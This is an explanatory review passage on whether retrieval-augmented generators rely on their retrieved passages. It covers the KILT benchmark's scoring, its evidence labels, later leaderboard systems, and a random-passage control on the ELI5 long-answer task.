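# Do retrieval-augmented generators use their retrieved passages? Evidence from the KILT benchmark and later studies

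## Retrieval-augmented generation, the KILT benchmark and what "using" a passage means

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in two steps. A retriever searches a collection of text for passages that match the question, and a generator, which is a language model, then writes the answer with those passages in its input. Search assistants and tools for querying a company's files commonly work this way.

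People who rely on such a system usually assume that its answers come from the passages. In 2021, researchers gained reason to doubt this when the top system on a long-answer leaderboard was found to write equally good answers when given random passages. The leaderboard was part of KILT, a benchmark that a team led from Facebook's AI laboratory released in 2020.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks, "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" The system's builders have already prepared an index. They cut their documents into short passages and used an encoder (a smaller neural network) to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects have vectors that lie close together. The retriever turns the question into a vector too, compares it with the stored ones and keeps the few passages that score highest. One of them probably comes from an encyclopaedia article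 on the tower and gives its height as 330 metres. The system joins the passages and the question into a single input, and the generator replies, word by word, "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall."

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their index held Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and their generator was BART, a model with 400 million parameters. They trained the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions, and they trained both on questions and answers alone, without marking which passage was the right one. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

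p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the weight that the retriever assigns to a passage, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator writes the answer with that passage in its input. Under this formula, the passages can affect the answer but need not. If each answer's probability stays the same whichever passage the generator receives, the retriever's weights scale the probabilities of all answers by the same amount, and retrieval has no effect on what the system writes. Training rewards correct answers, which a generator can produce with or without the passages.

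*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews later designs that rewrite the question before the search, re-rank or trim the passages after it, or let the model decide whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The default is still to join the passages and the question in one input.

People often give two arguments for trusting such systems, both of which Lewis and colleagues made in 2020. The first is that operators can add new information without retraining the model. A new antenna raised the Eiffel Tower from 324 to 330 metres in March 2022, and a model trained before then has only the old figure, but its operators can add a page with the new one to the index. They can also add private files that no model saw in training. The second argument is that readers can check an answer against the retrieved passage. Both arguments depend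 on the answer coming from that passage. If the generator still writes 324, updating the index hasn't helped, and if the answer came from somewhere else, the listed sources are a poor guide to its origin.

The answer may well have come from the generator's own store of facts. Training on large amounts of text leaves a model able to state many things closed-book, meaning with no retrieved passages in the input. A large model needs no passage to give the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, because that fact appears on a great many web pages. This store is usually called parametric memory, since it is held in the model's parameters, or trained weights. Lewis and colleagues counted it as an asset because Wikipedia alone could not answer some of the questions in one of their test sets, and the generator could fall back on its memory for those. Tang and colleagues point out that the public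 text collections behind the usual question-answering benchmarks are older than the models that researchers now evaluate on them, so part of every score is recall.

### What KILT contains

KILT stands for Knowledge Intensive Language Tasks. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, built it partly to remove a practical nuisance. Datasets for this kind of work each had their own format and their own version of Wikipedia, and a team that wanted to try one system on several of them often had to rebuild its index every time. Petroni and colleagues moved eleven existing datasets onto a single Wikipedia snapshot of 5.9 million articles, dated 1 August 2019. (In KILT's world the Eiffel Tower is still 324 metres tall.)

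The datasets cover five tasks:

- Fact checking, with the dataset FEVER, in which the system labels a claim as supported or refuted.
- Entity linking, with three datasets, in which it names the Wikipedia page that a marked name in a text refers to.
- Slot filling, with T-REx and Zero Shot RE, in which it completes a fact from a subject and a relation, such as "Albert Einstein" and "educated at".
- Open-domain question answering, with four datasets: Natural Questions (real Google queries), TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions each need two pages) and ELI5 (questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which call for long free-form explanations).
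- Dialogue, with Wizard of Wikipedia, in which it writes the next turn of a conversation.

That makes about 3.2 million examples, all chosen so that the snapshot contains the evidence. Petroni and colleagues left unanswerable questions for future work, so a system never earns credit on KILT for declining to answer when its passages are useless.

Each example includes provenance, meaning the Wikipedia pages and stretches of text that annotators marked as evidence for the answer. Most of these annotations came with the original datasets. To transfer them to the 2019 Wikipedia snapshot, Petroni and colleagues searched the matching page for the text closest to the original evidence. They dropped examples with poor matches from the development and test sets, which removed 18% of that data on average, excluding entity linking.

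For Natural Questions and ELI5, crowd workers also judged four candidate passages per question, and a passage entered the provenance if at least two of three workers found enough evidence in it. Agreement between workers was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.3 for Natural Questions and 0.1 for ELI5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 2,000 ELI5 test questions the workers reviewed, 600 ended up with provenance. The evidence labels are weakest for ELI5, the task with the longest answers, because an explanation of why the sky is blue is not contained in one sentence of one page the way a date of birth is.

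KILT's test answers are hidden. A team downloads the test questions, runs its system on its own machines and uploads its answers with a ranked list of pages. A server scores the file, and a public leaderboard shows the result. Because teams submit only their systems' output, the organisers cannot rerun a system with different passages. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists KILT's code as archived, with the last change in March 2022. Researchers continued to use the leaderboard after that date. *Stochastic RAG* (Zamani and Bendersky, 2024) compares its system with the leaderboard's entries as of February 2024.

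### How KILT scores an answer

KILT's answer score depends on the task. It uses accuracy when the output is a label or a page title, and exact match for short answers. To compute exact match, a script lowercases the system's answer and the accepted answers, removes articles and punctuation, and gives 1 point if the system's answer is then identical to any accepted answer and 0 otherwise. For example, "The Danube" matches "danube", but "the river Danube" does not.

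Exact match is unsuitable for paragraph-long explanations, so ELI5 uses ROUGE-L. This metric finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and relates its length to the length of both texts. Suppose the reference answer is "the sky looks blue because air scatters blue light" (nine words) and the system writes "the sky is blue because air scatters light" (eight words). They share seven words in order, so ROUGE-L in its balanced form is 2 × 7 / (9 + 8), or 0.82. If the system had written "absorbs" instead of "scatters", the explanation would be wrong but would still score 0.71. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, and a fluent answer on the right topic shares a good deal of wording with the reference whether or not it is correct. Dialogue uses F1, a similar overlap measure that ignores word order.

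R-precision measures retrieval quality. If the provenance for a question consists of R pages, R-precision is the share of those pages that appear among the system's top R pages. For most of the datasets R is 1, so the measure is simply whether the top page is the right one. HotpotQA always needs two pages, and FEVER needs two for about 12% of its claims, so a system can score one half in those cases. If a question has several alternative sets of evidence, the best score counts. R-precision is calculated over whole pages, so a system gets full credit for retrieving the right article even if the passage given to the generator came from the wrong part of it.

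The KILT score combines the two measurements. In the notation of Zamani and Bendersky, slightly simplified, it is

KILT score = (1 / N) × Σ_q 1[RP(q) = 1] × M(q)

where N is the number of questions, M(q) is the answer score for question q, RP(q) is its R-precision, and the bracketed term equals 1 if R-precision is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. An answer counts only when the system has also put a complete set of evidence pages at the top of its list. Three invented questions show the effect, with exact match as the answer score.

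| Question | System's answer | Top page on its list | Annotated page | Exact match | R-precision | Counts toward KILT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | 324 metres | Eiffel Tower | Eiffel Tower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which river flows through Vienna? | Danube | Danube | Vienna | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | Percy Shelley | Frankenstein | Frankenstein | 0 | 1 | 0 |
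| Mean | | | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The correct answer to the Vienna question gets no credit because the annotators marked only the page on Vienna, although an article on the Danube could well support the answer. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, noting that Wikipedia articles repeat information and that their provenance annotations might not be exhaustive.

A more important limit here is that the KILT score does not test whether the generator used the pages it retrieved. The launch announcement, Meta AI's *Introducing KILT, a new unified benchmark for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks* (2020), stressed the importance of considering "the specific information used to produce" an output. But the score compares the answer with one set of annotations and the page list with another, and no term in the formula connects the answer to the pages. The Eiffel Tower row would look the same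 whether the generator copied 324 from the article or produced it from memory without using the article in its input. Petroni and colleagues noted that the evidence for a prediction could even come from a different system, and that this would be hard to detect. In entity linking, one of their own baselines, which paired BART with a separate retriever, derived its evidence from its answer by listing whichever page had the title it had just given.

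### Use, support and benefit

Much of the disagreement over whether RAG systems "use" their passages comes from running together three relations.

*Use* has a causal meaning here. A generator used a passage if changing the passage's content or removing it would have changed the answer, or a claim in the answer.

*Support* is a relation between texts. A passage can support a claim whether or not it led the generator to produce that claim. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a test for support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". In their example, P gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. P therefore supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although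 the listener has to work out his age from the two dates. The test does not check whether the passage is true, so an outdated page can support an outdated claim.

*Benefit* is the rise in answer quality over closed-book answering when the system has its passages.

Researchers also use other terms for the distinction between use and support. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it backs an output and contributive if it influenced the model to produce it. They were thinking mainly of training data as the contributive source, and they observe that checking a statement against outside sources does little to explain why the model made it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the same terms to the text in a model's input.

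A passage can support an answer even if the model didn't use the passage to produce it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is given the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and a passage that names Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the passage. It may have taken the answer from the passage, or already had the answer and found a passage that matched. The output is the same either way, so Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the claim and influenced it.

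A passage that agrees with what the model already knows is also the hardest case to test. If an experimenter deletes it, the model still answers "Berlin", and the passage appears unused. If the experimenter instead changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the passage, the model might answer "Bonn", and the passage then counts as used because changing its contents changed the answer. Philosophers call an outcome with two sufficient causes overdetermined, and removing only one of those causes doesn't change the outcome. Experiments that remove passages and experiments that alter them can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, even when neither experiment is flawed.

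The reverse, use without support, happens when a model misreads a passage. Suppose the passage states that a new antenna added 6 metres and brought the Eiffel Tower to 330, and the model answers "336 metres". The model would not have made this error without the passage, yet no reader would accept "According to P, the tower is 336 metres tall". Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar case to explain why they trace causes. A search for influential text finds the sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting text may miss.

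The benefit can be negative even when the model uses a passage and the passage supports its answer. For example, a model that would have correctly answered "330 metres" closed-book may answer "324 metres" when given an outdated page from 2019.

A passage can help a model answer correctly without supporting the answer. Lewis and colleagues noted that a document with clues can contribute to a correct answer that it does not contain word for word. For example, a small model might fail to name the novel that opens with "Call me Ishmael" without retrieved passages, but succeed when its input includes a passage on Herman Melville's years aboard whaling ships. The model would have used the passage and benefited from it, but a reader checking the answer against the passage would find no mention of the line.

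Benefit is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because the closed-book comparison is often between two different systems. Petroni and colleagues' baselines include one BART model trained without passages and another trained with three passages in front of each question. A gap between their scores could come from the passages or from the difference in training, and any part that came from training would remain if someone replaced the passages with irrelevant ones. Even within a single model, adding encyclopaedic text might lead to longer and more formal answers, which a word-overlap metric may reward. The answer would then depend on the presence of a passage but not on its contents. Tang and colleagues therefore credit retrieval with a correct answer to a particular question only if the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer.

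Few experiments can settle all of this at once, and most methods reach only one or two of the three relations.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Use | Support | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Compare answers and page lists with annotations | No | Partly: the page, not the claim | Only beside a closed-book score |
| Random-passage control | Rerun the system with unrelated passages in place of the retrieved ones | Yes, but can miss it where memory and passage agree | No | Partly: the share that depends on relevant passages |
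| Counterfactual substitution | Change a fact in the passages to a false value and see which value the model reports | Yes, even where the model had the answer already | No | No |
| Ablation and model internals | Delete parts of the input, or trace the computation inside the model | Yes, often claim by claim | No | No |
| Citation checks | Judge whether the cited passage backs the claim | No | Yes | No |
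| Citation checks combined with changed passages | Judge the citation, then alter or remove passages and rerun | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audits of deployed assistants | Put questions to a product and read the sources it lists | Seldom, since auditors rarely control the passages | Yes | Only if they can switch the search off |

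## What KILT leaderboard scores reveal about passage use, and what they cannot

KILT's published baselines show how much retrieval helps on each kind of task. Petroni and colleagues tested BART closed-book and then with three passages per question from DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval), a vector-based retriever. They also tested a system built by Lewis and colleagues, listed in KILT's results as RAG, which reads five passages. All scores below are for the hidden test questions and use a scale of 0 to 100.

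| Dataset | Answer score | BART, closed-book | BART + DPR | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Accuracy | 78.93 | 86.74 | 86.31 |
| T-REx | Accuracy | 45.06 | 59.16 | 59.20 |
| Zero Shot RE | Accuracy | 9.14 | 30.43 | 44.74 |
| Natural Questions | Exact match | 21.75 | 41.27 | 44.39 |
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 15.37 | 25.18 | 26.97 |
| TriviaQA | Exact match | 32.39 | 58.55 | 71.27 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | F1 | 12.86 | 15.19 | 13.11 |
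| ELI5 | ROUGE-L | 20.55 | 17.41 | 14.05 |

Retrieved passages nearly double BART's score on Natural Questions and more than triple it on Zero Shot RE, which is especially hard without passages because its test questions ask about relations that never occur in the training data. The gain on FEVER is smaller. FEVER has only two labels, and a claim's wording is a strong clue to its label. Petroni and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that labelled 79% of claims correctly from their text alone.

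Retrieval improves scores little or not at all when the answers are longer. In dialogue, RAG scores 13.11, below the 13.53 scored by T5, a closed-book model about half the size of BART. On ELI5, BART scores three points lower with passages than without them, and RAG scores lower still.

The passages brought no benefit on ELI5 as measured by ROUGE-L, but the drop in score does not show that the generators ignored them. A generator that ignored its passages should do about as well as closed-book BART, unless the difference came from training the two versions separately. The passages may even have had a strong effect, for example by making the answers less like chatty Reddit posts and more like encyclopaedia entries, which would lower ROUGE-L.

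### Accuracy when the right page comes first

The leaderboard's three scores also make it possible to compare a system's answers on questions where it found the right page with its answers on the rest. Let a be the mean answer score, r the R-precision and k the KILT score, all written as fractions. Where a single page is enough evidence, r is the share of questions with a right page at the top, and only those questions add to k. It follows that

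mean answer score with a right page on top = k / r

mean answer score on the remaining questions = (a − k) / (1 − r)

For RAG on Natural Questions, the first line gives 0.3269 / 0.5949, or 55%, and the second gives 0.1170 / 0.4051, or 29%. The next table repeats the calculation for the other datasets except FEVER and HotpotQA, where the formula doesn't work because of half-scores for R-precision.

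| Dataset | RAG's answer score, right page on top | RAG's answer score, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Shot RE | 69% | 17% |
| T-REx | 81% | 51% |
| Natural Questions | 55% | 29% |
| TriviaQA | 78% | 65% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (F1) | 15.1 | 10.3 |
| ELI5 (ROUGE-L) | 15.4 | 13.9 |

A generator that uses its passages would produce gaps like those in the upper rows, but the gaps could also have other causes. Questions about famous subjects may be easy for both components, because the retriever finds the right page easily and the generator already has the answer in parametric memory. Answers would then be better when the right page is ranked first, even if the generator never used it.

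Two other complications make the gap look smaller than it should. RAG reads five passages, so the right page can be in its input without being ranked first. On Natural Questions, a right page ranked first for 59% of the questions and in the top five for 67%. The annotations are also incomplete, so some pages that count as wrong contain the answer. In TriviaQA, some pages that count as right also lack the evidence. Its builders marked pages automatically, by searching for the answer on the pages of things named in the question, and they estimated that about 80% of the marked pages contain the evidence.

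The TriviaQA row is uncertain for another reason. RAG's exact match is about ten points lower on the development questions, whose answers are public, than on the test questions. On the development questions, the same calculation gives 73% against 50%, a gap of 23 points instead of 13.

An experiment with a later KILT system helps separate the effect of the passages from the difficulty of the questions. In *FiD-Light*, Hofstätter, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave their generator only gold passages, for hard and easy questions alike, and it answered 63.9% of the Natural Questions development set correctly. With ordinary retrieval, a version of the same size answered 52.6% of the test set correctly, with 64% accuracy when the top-ranked page was right and 25% otherwise. Accuracy on all questions with gold passages was thus about as high as accuracy with ordinary retrieval on the questions where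 retrieval succeeded. If question difficulty explained the whole gap between 64% and 25%, the overall figure with gold passages should have stayed near 53%. The comparison is rough because it uses two different sets of questions, but it suggests that the generator's answers to short factual questions depended heavily on the passages it was given.

Gold passages had much less effect when Hofstätter and colleagues merely added them to the usual forty, raising the KILT score on Natural Questions from 41.4 to 44.9. One reason is that the forty already included a relevant passage for about 85% of the questions. The generator's difficulty was often picking it out.

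On ELI5, answers score about the same whether or not the top retrieved page is one the annotators approved. RAG ranked an approved page first for only 11% of the 600 test questions, so its score of 15.4 on those questions is based on 66 answers. On the larger development set of 1,507 questions, RAG scores 16.2 with an approved page on top and 16.1 without. BART with DPR scores slightly lower with an approved page, at 17.6 against 18.7.

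### A better KILT score from unused pages

Since the KILT score only compares a submission with the annotations, a team could combine answers from one system with pages from another. Suppose it took closed-book BART's answers to the ELI5 questions and attached DPR's list of pages. The answers average 20.55, and DPR has a right page on top for 10.67% of the questions. If the quality of BART's answers is unrelated to whether DPR finds the page, the expected KILT score is

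0.1067 × 20.55 = 2.19

That beats both real retrieval systems, BART with DPR (1.90) and RAG (1.69), although the stitched system's generator never received a passage. The result would hold even if the independence assumption were somewhat wrong. The stitched system would fall behind BART with DPR only if BART's answers averaged below 17.8, instead of 20.55, on the questions where DPR succeeds.

A better retriever would raise the score further. Petroni and colleagues trained a version of DPR on eight of KILT's datasets at once, which reached an R-precision of 15.5% on ELI5. Pairing its pages with the same closed-book answers would give a KILT score of about 3.19, compared with 2.62 for "Read before Generate", a system that later led the ELI5 leaderboard.

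Combining closed-book BART's answers with DPR's pages would score lower than BART with DPR on most of the short-answer tasks. On Natural Questions, the combination would score about 11.8, compared with 30.06 for BART with DPR. The gap is smaller on FEVER, where it would score at most 43.7, compared with 47.68. The combination loses because BART answers too few questions correctly from memory, and the scoring rule would allow a model with a better memory to win. To match BART with DPR on Natural Questions, a closed-book model would need to answer about 55% of the questions for which DPR finds the page.

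Petroni and colleagues gave their closed-book baselines no KILT scores, reasoning that those models had no straightforward way to supply provenance. The scoring server cannot enforce that decision on other teams' entries.

### Do KILT's evidence labels mark the helpful passages?

Even a page list that accurately reports what the generator used earns credit only if the annotators marked the same pages. For ELI5, the annotators agreed little better than chance, and Petroni and colleagues showed them only passages that came from four of KILT's own baseline retrievers and shared at least 10% of their words with a reference answer. A new retriever that finds a useful explanation on a page none of the four had returned will usually get no credit for it.

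Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how well KILT's provenance labels predict a good answer on five KILT datasets, not including ELI5. For each question, they retrieved 50 passages, had a generator answer from them and scored the answer. They also used the provenance labels to identify relevant passages and scored each list of passages with standard retrieval measures, which are higher when a list contains more relevant passages or ranks them nearer the top. They then tested whether questions with better lists also had better answers, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely.

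With KILT's labels, tau ranged from 0.01 to 0.22, depending on the dataset, the retriever and the measure. It was highest for Natural Questions and at most 0.06 for FEVER and Wizard of Wikipedia. The simpler rule of counting a passage as relevant if it contains the answer did better on the three question-answering datasets, with values from 0.22 to 0.41. Having another language model, Mistral 7B, judge relevance mostly gave values near zero.

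Salemi and Zamani's own method, eRAG, feeds the generator one passage at a time and uses the score of the resulting answer as that passage's label. These labels correlated with the quality of the final answer, with a tau of 0.30 to 0.64.

Passages can matter substantially even when tau for KILT's labels is low. When both quantities are yes or no, tau can be calculated from percentages like those given earlier. RAG's 55% and 29% on Natural Questions correspond to a tau of only about 0.26, although accuracy nearly doubles between them. Salemi and Zamani also counted every passage from an annotated page as relevant, even if it covered a different part of the subject, which would weaken any correlation. Their generator was a T5 model with only 60 million parameters, and a larger one might use its passages differently.

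eRAG's high correlations could also arise without the generator using its passages. If a model has memorized the answer, it will answer correctly whichever passage it receives. Every passage then gets a good label and the final answer is also correct, which raises the correlation. Identifying the passages that mattered would require subtracting the model's closed-book score on the same question from each passage's score.

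### Later leaderboard entries

Systems submitted after 2020 raised KILT scores a good deal, and their developers seldom tested whether the answers depended on the passages.

Among those who worked on the shorter tasks, Glass, Rossiello and colleagues (2022), in *Re2G*, came closest to testing whether better retrieval causes better answers. Their system retrieves 12 passages by keyword search and 12 with DPR, reranks them with a second model and passes the best five to BART. Its KILT score on Natural Questions was 43.56, compared with 32.69 for RAG. They took every case in which Re2G answered better than their earlier system, KGI, and counted how often it had also ranked a correct passage higher. It had done so in 68% of cases on T-REx, 67% on FEVER and 61% on Natural Questions, but in only 37% on TriviaQA and 28% on Wizard of Wikipedia.

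Glass and colleagues concluded that at least a third of the improvement had some other source. They suggested that a generator trained with better passages writes better answers even when the passages it gets at test time are no better. If they are right, part of the apparent benefit of retrieval is stored in the generator's weights by the end of training. However, they do not give the share of cases in which Re2G ranked a correct passage higher and the answer stayed the same. If that share were also around 60%, the better ranking would not explain any of the improvement.

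On TriviaQA, the last stage of training lowered the re-ranker's R-precision from 72% to 60%, but the passages it then chose led to much better answers. Glass and colleagues took this as a sign that TriviaQA's provenance labels are incomplete. A team working only towards the KILT score would have had a reason to undo the improvement.

From 2022, FiD-Light led six of KILT's tasks. It belongs to a family of systems called Fusion-in-Decoder, in which the model's encoder reads each passage separately and its decoder writes an answer from all the results together. To save time, FiD-Light sends the decoder only a few vectors for each passage. Hofstätter and colleagues also trained it on KILT's labels to write the numbers of the relevant passages before its answer. They call these numbers source pointers and use them to move the selected passages to the top of the submitted list.

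Hofstätter and colleagues considered treating source pointers as a record of what the model used, but decided against it. They reasoned that reordering an explanation after the fact would corrupt it, whereas they could process the pointers further if they did not present them as an explanation. They describe picking the source passages as a separate task that the model carries out alongside writing the answer.

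Much of FiD-Light's lead came from that task. Its largest version scored 58.4 for its answers on Natural Questions, while two other systems of the same family had the best answer scores, 61.2 and 61.3. The submissions for those two included answers but no pages, so they had no KILT score to compare with the best one, FiD-Light's 51.1.

Hofstätter and colleagues also sorted FiD-Light's outputs into four groups by whether the answer and the passage were right. On TriviaQA, a large share had the right answer but the wrong passage. They attributed this to noisy labels, which is plausible given how that dataset was built. But the same pattern would appear if the model answered from memory, and the counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

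In 2024, Zamani and Bendersky extended FiD-Light by training it directly to raise its KILT score. Their method samples sets of passages and possible answers during training and makes the combinations that score well more likely. The largest version's score rose from 51.1 to 53.0 on Natural Questions and also improved on the other six datasets they tried. They report no experiments with changed or missing passages. This training rewards a right answer that comes with a right page, whether or not the model drew the answer from that page.

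*GripRank* (2023) has the best dialogue score among the entries that Zamani and Bendersky list. It describes KILT as meant to measure whether a system retrieves the provenance and then bases its answer on that evidence. However, *GripRank* lists the usual KILT metrics, which do not test whether the answer came from the evidence.

The evaluations of Re2G, FiD-Light and Zamani and Bendersky's system all left out ELI5, the dataset on which retrieval had looked least useful. Su, Li and colleagues (2022) included it in *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*, aiming to make long answers more faithful to their sources. In their system, an added component estimates how likely each retrieved sentence is to contain evidence, and the generator can copy words from the sentences that score well. They also first trained the system to restore masked words in a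 text with the help of retrieved documents.

Su and colleagues tested whether their system used its retrieved paragraphs by replacing them with random ones from Wikipedia when the system answered questions. ROUGE-L fell from 24.72 to 22.84, slightly below the 23.26 of closed-book BART, so the system's answers depended on having relevant passages. But they report this test only for MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries with answers written by crowd workers, not for ELI5.

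In another analysis, they grouped questions from both datasets by how many word sequences the retrieved documents shared with the reference answer, and checked whether answers improved as the overlap grew.

| Overlap between documents and reference answer | MS MARCO: questions | MS MARCO: ROUGE-L | ELI5: questions | ELI5: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 6,980 | 24.72 | 1,570 | 26.35 |
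| Above 0.4 | 3,493 | 28.59 | 460 | 27.09 |
| Above 0.6 | 1,470 | 34.38 | 109 | 27.52 |
| Above 0.8 | 489 | 46.29 | 27 | 27.17 |

On MS MARCO the score nearly doubles, as expected if the generator takes wording from its documents. On ELI5 it rises by about one point, even when the documents contain most of the reference answer's wording. Su and colleagues interpret the figures for both datasets as evidence that better documents lead to better answers. For ELI5 the effect is very small, and the last row is based on 27 questions.

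The leaderboard figures for the same system agree with this. Its ROUGE-L is 24.53, its R-precision is 10.83% and its KILT score is 2.62, so its answers average a ROUGE-L of 24.2 when a correct page is ranked first and 24.6 when it isn't. For the previous leader, the system that wrote equally good answers from random passages, the averages are 22.1 and 23.3. (Su and colleagues' table gives the newer system's ROUGE-L as 27.13, but a comparison with Petroni and colleagues' baselines shows that the table's F1 and ROUGE-L headings are swapped.)

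On the ELI5 development questions, the model in "Read before Generate" scores 26.46, well above closed-book BART's 22.69. Some of the difference may come from relevant passages and some from the model's different design and additional training. Running the random-passage control on ELI5 as well would have shown how much each contributed.

### KILT in 2026

Researchers still cite KILT, and its datasets have outlasted the competition for the top of its leaderboard. Salemi and Zamani used the public development sets to test evaluation methods, which requires no submission. In their survey of November 2026, Tang and colleagues list KILT among the current resources for evaluating retrieval systems and say it is meant to judge task performance and evidence provenance together. The same list includes toolkits such as BERGEN, which, unlike KILT's server, let researchers run the retriever and generator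 themselves and change one component at a time.

The KILT score encourages systems to list the pages that annotators marked, whether or not the generator used them. Some descriptions credit the benchmark with more than this. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents KILT as "encouraging models to cite the passages they used".

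## The random-passage experiment on KILT's long-answer task

A team can change the passages given to its own system and check whether the answers get worse. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) did this in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* with their system, which had just topped KILT's ELI5 leaderboard.

### The system

ELI5's training questions come without evidence pages, so Krishna and colleagues trained their retriever, C-REALM, on questions and answers alone, starting from an existing retriever called REALM. At each training step, an encoder turned 12,288 questions and their answers into vectors. Training then moved each question's vector q_i closer to the vector of its own answer, a_i, and away from the other answers in the batch, by lowering

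loss = −Σ_i log [ exp(q_i · a_i) / Σ_j exp(q_i · a_j) ]

The fraction approaches 1 when a question matches its own answer far better than any other. At test time, Wikipedia passages replace the answers, on the assumption that a passage about how jellyfish live without brains, for example, will resemble a Reddit answer on the same subject. This training raised R-precision on the development questions from 6.6% to 13.3%.

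The generator was a Routing Transformer with 486 million parameters, slightly larger than BART. An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, relates every word to all the words before it, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs. The Routing Transformer mostly relates words to their near neighbours. In the version trained on PG-19, a collection of about 28,000 books published before 1919, only the last two layers also relate words to distant ones with related content, according to *Efficient Content-Based Sparse Attention with Routing Transformers* (2020). Krishna and colleagues chose this version because it wrote long, coherent text. Their earlier attempts, some of which used Wikipedia for pre-training, had produced very short and sometimes incoherent answers.

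They then trained the generator further on ELI5's 272,634 training examples, placing the seven best passages before each question. The resulting system scored 23.2 ROUGE-L on the test questions. *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering* (Roy, 2021) gives its KILT score as 2.36, which is higher than the 1.90 of BART with DPR.

These scores depend on a setting called p. The generator draws each next word at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to p. Krishna and colleagues used 0.6 for their best entry and also tested 0.9. Readers found the answers at 0.9 more coherent but less relevant than those at 0.6.

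### Replacing the passages

For the control, Krishna and colleagues took the trained system and replaced its seven retrieved passages with paragraphs picked at random from Wikipedia. They ran both versions on ELI5's 1,507 development questions. The generator had learned to write with relevant passages in its input, so if it depended on them, paragraphs on unrelated subjects should have led it astray. (Roy's blog post describes the control as a model fine-tuned with random passages, but the research paper describes a swap at test time only.)

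The table gives the results for p = 0.6, with the top-ranked Reddit answers for comparison.

| Measure | With retrieved passages | With random passages | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 24.42 | 24.20 | |
| Words also in the retrieved passages | 52.3% | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| Two-word sequences also in the retrieved passages | 9.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Nouns and numbers in the retrieved passages but not the question | 34.4% | 31.7% | 28.8% |
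| Nouns and numbers in the random passages but not the question | 11.9% | 12.1% | 15.1% |

ROUGE-L hardly changed. At p = 0.9 the difference was smaller still, 22.62 against 22.56.

The random version also shared almost as many words with the retrieved passages as the original version did, although it never received them. Anyone who writes about solar flares will use many of the words in Wikipedia's article on them, with or without reading it. Without the control, a researcher could easily have taken the 52.3% as a sign that the generator used its passages. The last row shows that the random version also didn't borrow from the paragraphs it received.

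Answers that shared more words with their passages did not score noticeably higher. The Spearman correlation between word overlap and ROUGE-L was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship.

The retriever often failed to find the right page, so its passages might have been nearly as useless as random ones. In that case, the experiment would show little about whether the generator uses good passages. Krishna and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the questions for which at least one of the seven retrieved passages came from an annotated page, about 23% of the total. ROUGE-L was 23.74 with the retrieved passages and 23.91 with random ones. This check is only partial, because ELI5's page labels are unreliable and a passage from the right page can still be the wrong paragraph. A run with gold passages would have been a firmer test, but the paper does not report one.

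Human readers saw no clear difference either. Twenty volunteers read pairs of answers in random order and chose the one that answered the question better. At p = 0.6, they preferred the answer generated with retrieved passages 78 times (40%) and the one generated with random passages 64 times (33%), with 51 ties. At p = 0.9, they preferred the random-passage answer 63 times (37%) and the retrieved-passage answer 52 times (31%), with 54 ties. Across both settings, they chose retrieved-passage answers 130 times and random-passage answers 127 times.

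There were small signs that the passages did something. One is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ_i log p(w_i | all the words before w_i) )

Retrieval lowered the generator's perplexity from 18.1 to 17.8 (lower is better), which means that it gave each word of the reference answers about 1.7% more probability on average. Perplexity can detect such a small effect because it averages over many words and the generator is given the true beginning of the answer at every step. When the generator had to write the answer itself, this gain did not lead to better scores.

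Another sign is the gap in nouns and numbers, 34.4% against 31.7%. In an answer with 40 such words, this is about one extra word from the passages. The gap was similar at p = 0.9 (32.4% against 30.2%), so it is probably not an accident of sampling.

A few volunteers also judged which answer was more factually correct. At p = 0.6, they chose the version with retrieved passages ten times and the version with random passages twice, with nine ties. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time. Krishna and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few ratings. At p = 0.9, with 82 ratings, the random version was chosen slightly more often.

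### Questions that repeat in the training data

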